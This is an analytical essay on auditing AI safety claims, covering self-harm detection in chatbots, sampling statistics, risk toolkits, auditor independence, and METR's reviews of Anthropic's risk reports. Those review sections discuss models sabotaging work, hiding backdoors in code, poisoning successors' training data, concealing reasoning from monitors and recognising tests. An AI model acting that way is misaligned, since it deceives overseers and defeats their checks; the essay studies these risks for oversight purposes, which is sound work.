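The evidence needed for each setting might look like this:

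| Setting | Evidence | Who holds it | What would count as failure (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Replies when signs of self-harm build up slowly | Provider | Clinicians judge more than 10% of replies inadequate |
| General assistant | Samples of flagged and unflagged conversations | Provider | The detector misses more than 10% of users at risk |
| General assistant | Whether the suggested help was available | Provider, helplines and users | Users get a helpline that doesn't serve their country |
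| General assistant | Incident reports and the company's response | Provider and families | Nobody reviews a reported death within a week |
| School counselling | Model version, instructions and filters in use | Provider and supplier | The supplier learns of a model change only after it happens |
| School counselling | Times of disclosures and alerts | Supplier | An urgent alert takes more than five minutes |
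| School counselling | What staff did after each alert | School (deployer) | No trained adult contacts the pupil the same day |
| School counselling | Cover at night and in the holidays | School (deployer) | A pupil waits for a reply that nobody is there to give |
| School counselling | What pupils believe about privacy | Pupils | Most pupils don't know that staff may receive an alert |

The provider of a general assistant holds most of the evidence, except for what happened to the user afterwards. In the school, the provider knows the model, the supplier has the logs and the school knows what its staff did, so none of them alone can follow a disclosure from the first message to the outcome. The auditor could ask them to attach the same anonymous case number to the message, the alert and the staff's response.

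The Department for Education makes suppliers responsible for assuring that companies further up the supply chain meet the standards. Suppliers can do this only if their contracts entitle them to the provider's test results and to notice of changes. They also need to know which safeguards they are getting. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, short notes that carry serious warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation to later ones. An auditor can't assume that a school product built on the same model has these summaries.

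### What field evidence can show

**Content samples** show how the system responded to real people. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for auditing platforms under the Digital Services Act that combines sampling with legal analysis. The auditor draws a sample suited to one risk and writes a codebook that turns the relevant rules into questions about each item. At least two people answer the questions for every item, the auditor measures how often they agree, and a team of experts settles the disagreements. The auditor can sample content before moderation to learn what people post, or after it to learn what users still see.

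For the school chatbot, the codebook could ask whether the pupil disclosed a risk, whether the reply directed them to human help and whether the law or the school's policy required an alert. The auditor could compare the model's draft replies with what pupils saw after filtering.

A simple random sample would mostly contain irrelevant messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 1,000 messages would have only about a 39% chance of containing one. Sekwenz and colleagues discuss stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the material into groups and samples each separately. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of a million conversations, and the auditor finds that 1,200 of the flags (60%) are correct. The auditor also reads 2,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and finds one missed disclosure of suicidal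 thoughts. This suggests that the detector missed about 500 disclosures in total, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 2,800. The detector may therefore have caught anywhere from 30% to 99% of disclosures. An auditor who read only the flagged conversations would not have seen this uncertainty.

The readers' judgement adds more uncertainty. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If two raters each approve 80% of replies, they will agree 68% of the time by chance, so 74% agreement, the middle of that range, is only slightly better than chance. Until a codebook and training have made the ratings more consistent, they can't reliably show whether replies meet a limit of 5% inadequate.

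Interviews can explain behaviour that logs do not. If alerts fall by half, pupils may be doing better, or they may have learned that staff receive alerts and stopped confiding in the chatbot. Interviewing pupils could show which is more likely, and interviewing staff could show whether they mute alerts during lessons. But the pupils who feel least safe may refuse to take part, so interviews cannot establish how common a problem is.

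**Incidents and complaints** show that a failure can happen and often how it happened. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. A complaints system would probably not have revealed the danger in time, because nobody else knew. Surveys can reach people who never complained. In a Mental Health UK survey cited by Peart and colleagues, 11% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health reported receiving harmful information about suicide. Such answers depend on memory and on what people consider harmful, so an auditor should use them to decide what to investigate.

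**Staged or randomised roll-out** provides the best evidence that a measure caused an improvement. If 100 schools want a new alert system and the supplier can install it in 20 a month, drawing lots for the order lets the auditor fairly compare schools that have the system with schools still waiting. Every school eventually gets it.

The outcome has to be common enough to measure. A trial needs about 90 disclosures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in same-day follow-up from 50% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a halving of a harm that affects one pupil in 10,000, it needs about 470,000 pupils in each group. Assigning whole schools by lot raises both numbers, because pupils at the same school share staff and circumstances. A trial could therefore show that pupils get help sooner, but probably not that fewer come to serious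 harm.

**Continuous monitoring** can detect a change after the audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes setting limits for a system and continuously estimating the risk that it exceeds them. Suppose a supplier normally gets 100 alerts a month across 50 schools. If alerts arrive independently, the standard deviation is about 10, so the supplier could investigate any month with fewer than 70 or more than 130. A single school would average two alerts a month and, even if everything worked, would get none in about one month in seven. The supplier therefore has to do this monitoring, because a school would not notice most failures.

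Frequent checks need wide limits because a weekly test at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years, compared with about 13% for limits three standard deviations from the average. Counting alerts also cannot reveal disclosures that the detector has always missed. Staff can partly make up for this by regularly sending scripted messages through the live service and checking that the alerts arrive.

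### Comparing results from different settings

If every audit is tailored to its setting, readers may be unable to compare audits, and companies may use the setting to excuse poor results. If a detector misses 20% of disclosures, its supplier could argue, perhaps correctly, that the pupils are at low risk, that counsellors will notice the disclosures it misses, or that more alerts would overwhelm the staff.

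Auditors have no common method. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that examined how systems work together and with their surroundings. These contained more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. The share of documents that only conceptualise or propose an audit is 65.5% in the paper's results and "over 66%" in its discussion. Only four of the 58 assessed oversight, meaning whether someone has clear authority to act. A school's alert depends on someone having that authority. The searches date from November 2024, so newer work may have filled some of the gaps.

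People with the same data can reach opposite conclusions. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly rated people as high risk. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score matched the same rate of reoffending in each group. Choosing either measure as the locally appropriate one would have decided whether the tool was judged fair.

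A good compromise is to require the same reporting fields everywhere but let each setting have its own limits. An invented report on one detector could contain:

| Field | General assistant | School counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Mostly adults, in many countries | Pupils aged 11 to 18 at 50 schools |
| Signs missed in a shared test | 12 of 200 (6%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Signs missed in a local sample | 5 of 60 (8%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
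| Harmless conversations flagged | 1% | 4% |
| Time until a person responds | No person responds | 25 minutes by day, 11 hours at night |
| Limit on missed signs | 10%, set by the company | 5%, set by the schools' governors |

The same result on the shared test is within the assistant's limit but outside the school's. A reader who considers 10% too lenient can apply a different limit to the published counts. Percentages without counts can mislead. OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could describe a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

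Without common fields, platforms report different details about their samples. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Snapchat gave a margin of error of 5 percentage points for its daily samples, while YouTube called its samples statistically significant without making their size clear.

Common fields do not stop a company from choosing a weak limit, so the company should set the limit and give its reasons before the test, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If it wants a more lenient limit than similar services, it should have to prove that its setting differs. For example, a supplier that relies on counsellors to catch missed disclosures would need records showing that the counsellors catch them. Some failures, such as encouraging a child to self-harm, should count against a product in every setting.

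A certification scheme could supply the shared test for schools. According to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*, the Department for Education is considering a consultation on such a scheme for generative AI products. Suppliers might train their products to pass the shared test, so the local sample would still be necessary.

### The UK government's template

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September for public bodies that build, buy or use AI, combines a common scale with local limits. Teams answer questions about intended users, other affected people, vulnerable users and outside suppliers. They record each risk, its owner and its treatment in a workbook, and reassess risks when circumstances change, for example after a model update. Ideally, the department's board should sign off the department's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing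 to take. The toolkit also encourages departments to keep a central log and share it with the government's digital and technology teams.

These records would give an auditor evidence on all five matters that a contextual audit must establish, but the auditor would still need samples, staff records and tests to determine whether a measure works.

The scoring is the weakest part. Teams rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The likelihood scale runs from "rare" (below 5%) to "almost certain" (above 80%), but it doesn't specify a time period or unit. If a chatbot misses 1% of disclosures and a group of schools has 100 disclosures a year, the risk per disclosure is "rare" and scores 1, but the chance of at least one miss in a year is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), which is "likely" and scores 4. With an impact of 5, the same risk scores 5 if teams rate it per disclosure and 20 if they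 rate it per year.

The impact table has levels for downtime, costs, complaints, staff turnover and media coverage, but none for injury or death. Teams can consult experts about harms the table leaves out, and they could give a death the maximum impact score of 5. Even then, a death with a 3% likelihood would score 5 overall, while a 3% increase in complaints with a 60% likelihood would score 12. Teams may weight the scores, but the formula doesn't require them to rank the death above the complaints.

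The toolkit also sets no minimum standard that applies whatever limits a department chooses. A department with the most "eager" risk appetite may accept a high risk to people's physical or mental well-being if the benefits could be exceptional and it takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk. One treatment the toolkit suggests for poor accuracy is to tell users that they rely on the output at their own risk. This warning may be reasonable for an analyst who can check a figure, but it does not protect a pupil in distress.

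A school service could still use the workbook if it added a line for injury and death, stated every likelihood per year and per disclosure, and ruled out some outcomes regardless of their benefits. An auditor should ask for the underlying estimates as well as the scores, because two services with the same score may face very different risks.

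## Writing a conclusion the evidence supports

After testing, an auditor can report on the risk itself ("the risk is low"), the company's argument ("the company has shown that the risk is low"), or the auditor's own work ("we carried out the agreed procedures"). With Anthropic's biology filter, the risk might be low because hardly anyone tries to build a biological weapon, even if Anthropic had tested the filter badly. An auditor could also send all 500 requests on an agreed list and still not know whether the risk is low or whether Anthropic's argument holds up.

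All three statements sound reassuring, so readers easily confuse them. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much they can differ. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and METR has reviewed parts of several.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

| Review | Scope | What METR saw | Control over publication | Is the risk low? | Does Anthropic's argument show it? |
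|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full drafts, an internal review, test data and staff interviews | METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist | Yes | Yes, with reservations |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The report and other non-public material | METR's summary mentions no right to redact the review | Yes | No |
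| October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to 15 July | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither | Probably | Not where it tries to rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models up to 15 July | The private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Yes | Not on its early-warning threshold, which the models may have crossed |

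*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, including a model hiding backdoors in code and a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded 16 claims on whether Anthropic had presented enough evidence, whether the reasoning supported the claim and whether METR agreed. METR agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two. It accepted the main conclusion and found no flaw serious enough to overturn it.

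In the pilot review, METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred in the public report. This procedural finding is useful, but it is not evidence that the risk is low, because it would be just as true if the risk were high.

Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Its argument relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument. It found that the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

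One missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose 20 people answered and none thought the model could replace a researcher. We could then be 95% confident that at most 14% of similar staff think it could. If one of the 20 had instead left the question blank but would have said yes, the bound would rise to 22%. A larger sample would fix this, but the staff could still all be wrong. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

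METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This evidence is relevant to the risk in May, but it cannot establish that Anthropic was right to release the model in February. An auditor judging a release decision should therefore set aside anything that became known afterwards.

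METR had relied on hindsight in March too. It considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak but still agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own measurements of the model's abilities and partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without an incident are weak evidence about rare events. If incidents happen independently, five weeks without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 0.6 a week, or one every 12 days. Sabotage could also have happened during those weeks without anyone noticing.

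### The August claims and the October findings

Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, as Constantin notes. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

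The size of this change is hard to judge. In the pilot review, METR had used both "low" and "very low" for the same conclusion, and less than ten months later Anthropic treated moving from one to the other as a change that needed explaining. An auditor should attach a range and a period to such words, for example "less than one chance in 1,000 over the next six months", or say that the evidence doesn't support a number.

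Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the "low" rating on eight numbered claims. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The table matches their findings to Anthropic's claims by subject:

| Anthropic's claim, August 2026 | METR's finding, October 2026 | Consequence for the conclusion |
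|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (claim 1) | Limited capability is the main reason to agree that the risk is low | The agreement weakens as models improve |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely (claim 3) | The report is "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | An auditor could not give a positive opinion on this claim |
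| Safeguards are likely, or somewhat likely, to prevent catastrophic harm (claims 5 and 6) | Examples missing from the public version suggest that monitoring is weaker than it appears | Readers of the public version would be too confident |
| The overall risk is low | METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk | A "low" rating in the next report would be weak evidence |

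The finding about capability matters most for anyone auditing mitigation measures. Safeguards that keep the risk low may also keep a company's next model safe if they keep up with it, but any protection that comes from a model not being good enough at hiding harmful work weakens with every improvement. Anthropic was already making heavy internal use of an unreleased model, Model 2, which it considered noticeably better than its predecessor at many tasks. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with the "low" rating might wrongly credit the safeguards.

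Claim 3 also shows how several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong-sounding conclusion. Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It judges that each makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". This reasoning works only if the four could fail for different reasons. If models can tell when they are being tested, both the assessment and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

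An auditor has to report how likely an assessment was to detect a problem as well as what it found, because the same clean result can leave very different levels of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that training has left a model misaligned, and that the assessment catches 75% of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment falls to about 6%. If misaligned models recognise the test and the assessment catches only 25% of them, the chance falls only to about 16%.

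### Low risk and a crossed threshold

In its November review of the August report's section on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which a conclusion of low risk does not rule out.

Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. According to SiliconANGLE, the company expects AI that improves AI to start to become a concern when it doubles the pace of progress from before AI began to accelerate the work. Anthropic said it had not reached that point, but was less confident in this assessment. In May, METR had raised a closely related objection, that the February argument did not account for how AI might speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

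The two organisations could agree about the risk and disagree about the threshold because an early-warning threshold is supposed to give a company time to prepare before the danger arrives. The risk may well be low when a model crosses it. An auditor who reported only that the risk was low would leave out that the model had crossed the threshold, which is the fact that should make the company act. Under the Illinois law, the auditor would have to address the threshold anyway if it was part of the company's framework.

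If the evidence is ambiguous, the auditor should also use METR's word "plausible" rather than force a yes or a no. The company's framework should specify what happens in that case. For an early warning, the sensible rule is to act as soon as a crossing is plausible, because waiting for proof would use up the time the warning was meant to provide.

### A record for each disputed claim

When the auditor and the company disagree about what the evidence means, the auditor can keep a short record for each disputed claim, which is more useful than a general statement such as "some uncertainty remains." The record includes the claim, the evidence for it, the strongest rival explanation of that evidence, what the auditor or the reader did not see, and what finding would reverse the conclusion.

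The auditor judges the evidence for a claim by asking whether it would have looked different if the claim were false. In the pilot report, Anthropic cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, because a model that is easy to trick may still be good at complex tasks.

The rival explanation should come from someone who believes it, or who at least has no stake in the claim, because an auditor who invents one may choose one that is easy to dismiss. The condition that would reverse the conclusion is the hardest part to write and the most useful. METR recommended that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, meaning the evidence that would change its conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

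The pilot review contains enough detail to fill in such a record for one of the two claims with which METR only mostly agreed:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On complex tasks, Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to |
| Evidence | Anthropic gave three reasons without ranking them; METR also saw unredacted samples from alignment tests and questioned staff |
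| Strongest rival explanation | Opus 4 might act on a harmful goal without ever writing it down, especially if training had put pressure on its written reasoning |
| Not seen | Readers did not see Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist of key assumptions |
| Finding that would reverse the conclusion (invented) | Researchers train a hidden goal into a copy of Opus 4, and on most complex tasks it pursues the goal without any trace in its reasoning or actions |

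The record shows that the claim was worded too vaguely. Anthropic did not specify how complex a task had to be, so finding that the model hid its reasoning on a short task would not have refuted the claim. METR suggested defining complexity by the length of task that the model could not complete while hiding what it was doing. With a limit of, say, 30 minutes, the experiment in the last row could give a clear result.

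An auditor also has to work out how the overall conclusion would change if the claim failed. METR thought the rival explanation was possible in theory, and its confidence in the low rating fell slightly. It still agreed with the rating because Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks and so could have done little with a hidden goal. For a more capable model, the same unanswered objection would matter much more. The auditor should carry open objections from one report to the next, even when they did not change the conclusion the first time.

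Such records take time, and a company could dispute every claim to delay the audit, so it makes sense to write them only for claims that would change the conclusion if false. Of the 16 claims in the pilot review, these are probably the three general ones about the model's abilities and goals, because Anthropic used them against all nine routes to sabotage.

### Qualified conclusions and disclaimers

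After weighing the evidence, an auditor who works to ISAE 3000 has to put the result into one of a few recognised forms. If everything is in order, the conclusion is unmodified. Otherwise, the form depends on whether the auditor found a failing or lacked evidence, and on how much of the subject the problem affects. The wording in this table is invented:

| | The problem affects one part | The problem affects the whole |
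|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a failing | Qualified: "Except on the API, where it missed too many requests, the filter met the criteria." | Adverse: "The filter did not meet the criteria." |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified: "Except on the API, which we could not test, the filter met the criteria." | Disclaimer: "We reach no conclusion on whether the filter met the criteria." |

A qualified conclusion is appropriate when the auditor can identify exactly what the problem affects and the rest of the findings are still useful. For example, if the auditor could not test the API, a hospital that uses only the app loses little. If the missing evidence could overturn all the other findings, the auditor should issue a disclaimer instead.

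The 300-request test is a harder case. No request got through, but the upper bound on the miss rate was 1% or 5.5%, depending on how similar the requests were, and in this example Anthropic had promised a rate of at most 5%. If the auditor also confirmed that the filter rarely blocks harmless questions and that Anthropic closes accounts on time, a qualified conclusion would effectively be that the filter met the criteria except for whether it stops dangerous requests. Stopping those requests is the filter's purpose, so the auditor should instead disclaim an overall conclusion and report separately on the criteria that the evidence did settle.

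A disclaimer should still contain the results. "No request out of 300 got through, but we cannot exclude a miss rate above 5%" is far more informative than "we reach no conclusion". The auditor may not use a disclaimer to avoid bad news. If two sound methods disagree about the filter's miss rate but both put it above the promised limit, the right conclusion is adverse. An auditor must also try to obtain the evidence before issuing a disclaimer. BDO had not done so for the ten provisions it disclaimed in its audit of X.

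Under ISAE 3000, a lack of evidence is not an acceptable reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through an engagement. Companies that expect a disclaimer may be tempted to ask for the cheaper engagement, and without this rule they could keep lowering the standard until their evidence was good enough.

METR's reviews don't follow these forms, which is an advantage in one respect. In May, a formal opinion on whether Anthropic had established its conclusion would have been adverse, and readers might have inferred that the model was dangerous. METR could explain that the argument failed but the conclusion was probably right. In October, reviewers who had read only Anthropic's own report had too little evidence for a positive opinion under ISAE 3000, but they could still offer a best guess. An expert's best guess is more useful than no opinion to officials and customers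 who have to make a decision anyway.

People may quote the guess as if it were an audit opinion. An auditor can make this less likely, and make the guess harder to use in advertising, by putting the verdict on the argument in the same sentence, for example: "The company has not shown that the risk is low, although our best guess is that it is."

### Levels of assurance

The form of a conclusion does not reveal how much work lies behind it or how far the auditor had to trust the company. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are meant to convey this:

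| Level | What it requires | What confidence it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company | Findings mainly about the properties of a particular system | Best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the whole company | Findings about risks at company level as well | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
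| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Findings that depend much less on the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent checking to expose a company that tries to mislead the auditor | Auditors can rule out deception that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

The accountants' scale of limited and reasonable assurance expresses how likely the auditor is to be wrong, while the AALs depend more on whose claims the auditor has to trust. An AAL-1 audit could involve thousands of careful tests and still give the wrong answer if the company gave the auditor a model with extra safeguards. Brundage and colleagues didn't grade METR's reviews, but the October one, for which METR read only the company's account, fits AAL-1 at best. The November assessment, which used extensive internal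 data, comes closer to AAL-2.

An assurance level describes the audit work and does not predict whether the result will be favourable. More access made METR more critical of Anthropic's threshold claim, but it could equally have settled the doubts.

The four provisional levels rank audits from less to more trustworthy, but none has a known error rate, because nobody has compared the conclusions auditors reach at each level with what later happened. Suppose one in ten favourable conclusions at AAL-1 later proved wrong, and one in 25 at AAL-2. Researchers would need about 280 audits at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so annual audits would take decades to produce that many, and some mistaken conclusions would never be discovered.

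Planting faults would be a faster test. A company could secretly disable the filter on one route to the model or remove a week of incident records, while an outside body holds the list of changes. If audits at AAL-2 found 18 out of 20 planted faults and audits at AAL-1 found 9, readers would have some idea of how well audits at each level detect faults. Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, so the results would be an upper limit on the detection rate for real faults. Until someone has run this test, an auditor who cites an AAL should present it as a description of access and method, not as a probability that the conclusion is right.

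### What the report has to disclose

Readers can judge a conclusion only if they know how the auditor reached it. Audit cards, a reporting format that Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, have six fields: who the auditors are, the scope, the method, the access they had, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the evaluation reports they examined left out important context such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

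The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of an outside evaluation, whereas an audit card records the conditions that applied. An auditor could use both by filling in the card and marking each point where the engagement fell short of AEF-1. For METR's October review, the card would record that Anthropic held a veto and didn't use it, and would list a single document under access.

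Neither format shows whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and even a poor audit can have a complete card. The card is still worth requiring, because without it a reader could not tell how much less METR saw for its October review than for its November assessment. A complete report on the biology filter would add the criteria and who chose them, the version tested, the dates, the failed tests and software errors, and the records of disputed claims. It would also state after which changes, such as a new fallback model, the conclusion would no longer hold.

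The process field should cover changes made after the company read a draft. Companies need a chance to correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues want them to do so without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. But corrections can hide how weak the original evidence was. An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the issues in its report, which is what a review should achieve. A reader who saw the published version without the footnote that gives these numbers would think Anthropic had made a better case from the start.

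METR solved this problem in May by publishing two reviews, one of the report it first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. It recommended that readers refer to the original and explained the differences in an appendix. Other auditors should do the same, because the first version shows how well a company judges its own risks before anyone corrects it.

Redacted evidence needs its own statement. The simplest case is that nothing important is missing, as METR could report, apart from exceptions noted in the text, for its study of AI agents inside four companies. If something important is missing, a reader needs to know what kind of evidence it is, which way it points, and whether the conclusion would stand without it. For the filter, an auditor might write:

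> We left out the wording of four successful attacks, which are our main evidence that the filter misses requests split across several messages. Without these attacks, our published results would suggest that the filter met the limit.

This gives attackers little useful information and prevents readers from drawing the opposite conclusion from the published results. METR did much the same in the October review when it disclosed that unpublished examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. The company can sometimes help by releasing a summary of redacted material. During the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to summarise redacted material on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the model, adjusted for better methods.

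Redaction is hardest to deal with when it removes most of the evidence, as it did in METR's November assessment. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret that evidence, and outsiders cannot weigh it.

When some of the evidence is redacted, an auditor should publish two conclusions, one based on all the evidence and one based only on the public evidence. METR came close to this in May, when it explained that Anthropic's report by itself would probably have led it to disagree. If the two conclusions match, the redactions matter little to readers. If the full evidence supports "low" and the public evidence supports only "unknown", readers can see that they are relying on the auditor's judgement for the whole difference.

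## Who may audit and who checks the auditors

Readers who rely on an auditor's judgement need to know what the auditor stands to gain or lose. An auditor of AI safeguards can often please the client by choosing one defensible assumption over another, whereas a financial auditor usually has to bend an accounting rule, which an inspector can later point to. In the test of the biology filter with 30 templates, the upper bound on misses is 4.6% if the auditor assumes a correlation of 0.4 between variants, and 5.5% if the auditor assumes 0.5. The promised limit was 5%, and a test without misses cannot show which assumption is right. An auditor who hopes to keep the client may choose 0.4 without noticing the bias.

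### What can bias an auditor

Payment is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Apollo Research charges AI companies a market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the work. These rules take away the direct reward for a favourable finding, but a company that dislikes the findings can still hire someone else next time. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, took none for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Both depend instead on donors, who have interests of their own. A public body could fund auditors through a levy on AI companies. This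 would avoid both problems, but it would need a law, and the size of the levy would limit how much auditing anyone could do.

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one and drop a strict one. X, for example, changed auditors after a negative report. A public authority could appoint the auditor instead, or a law could set a fixed term of several years during which the company cannot dismiss the auditor. The authority would need enough expertise to choose well, and a fixed term would also protect a poor auditor.

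Evaluators may also go easy on a company where they hope to work. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, recommends that experts who evaluate models for the European Commission take no job with any provider of general-purpose AI for 12 months afterwards. Most well-paid jobs for people with these skills are at such companies, so some of the best candidates would probably decline the evaluation work.

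Social ties are harder to regulate. An auditor can disclose them and remove the people concerned from the audit, but in such a small field this may exclude those who know most about the system. Disclosing friendships and relationships also intrudes on private life.

METR has described how its need for continued access affects its work. In its study of AI agents inside four companies, it let each one withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information. METR contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each choice may have been reasonable, but readers can't know which ones METR would have made if it hadn't needed the companies' goodwill. A legal right of access would remove that need, but staff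 might then disclose only what the law requires, and evaluators would lose the informal conversations in which they learn about undocumented training methods.

The last threat is technical. If an auditor uses one of Anthropic's models to grade Fable 5's answers, the grader may have the same blind spots as Fable 5. Using models from several companies helps less than expected. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if each judge misses 10% of faults, this much overlap in their errors could let up to 4.6% of faults escape all the judges, however many the auditor adds. Two reviewers whose errors were unrelated would both miss only 1% of faults.

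The remedy is to have people, or a simple program with fixed rules, repeat the checks the conclusion depends on. But experts' time is expensive, and a fixed program catches only the faults its developers anticipated.

### Rules in the EU and Britain

The EU has binding rules for experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate general-purpose models. They are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under Article 3, as the European Commission adopted it, the Commission must consider:

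- any shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- whether it has appointed the expert to conduct evaluations before;
- any contracts the expert has had with that provider or its competitors, going back at least 12 months from the evaluation.

The expert must declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The provider can raise objections, and the Commission may end the appointment if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

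The Commission must take an expert's past contracts into account, but it doesn't have to exclude the expert because of them. An expert whose contract with Anthropic ended last month could still evaluate an Anthropic model if the Commission considered that expert independent.

Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, had called the draft weaker than the rules of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency considers experts' industry employment over the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare interests from the previous five. Uuk also wanted the rules to cover research funding, access to computing and seats on advisory boards.

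But he accepted that strict rules could exclude many of the few qualified people, and proposed ignoring past ties until 2 August 2028. After that, a conflict involving any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. The Commission would also weigh older ties to the provider under evaluation, going back three years. This is a sensible compromise, because people who have just left an AI company often know best where its safeguards are weak.

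The final text includes a declaration of interests and a power to end appointments, both of which Uuk had requested. Article 3 does not restrict the later jobs of the Commission's own evaluators, who may see the model's weights, or require them to report those jobs. This is hard to justify, because Article 8 of the same Regulation requires a company's outside lawyers and technical experts who see the unredacted file to inform the Commission if they go to work for the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

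Article 3 does not apply to evaluators whom providers hire under the Code of Practice. The AI Office is developing a system to score these evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators should know the risk concerned, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office may still change its views as the field develops. Scores suit a young field better than a strict pass-or-fail test, which few evaluators might pass. But a high score for expertise should not offset a low score for independence.

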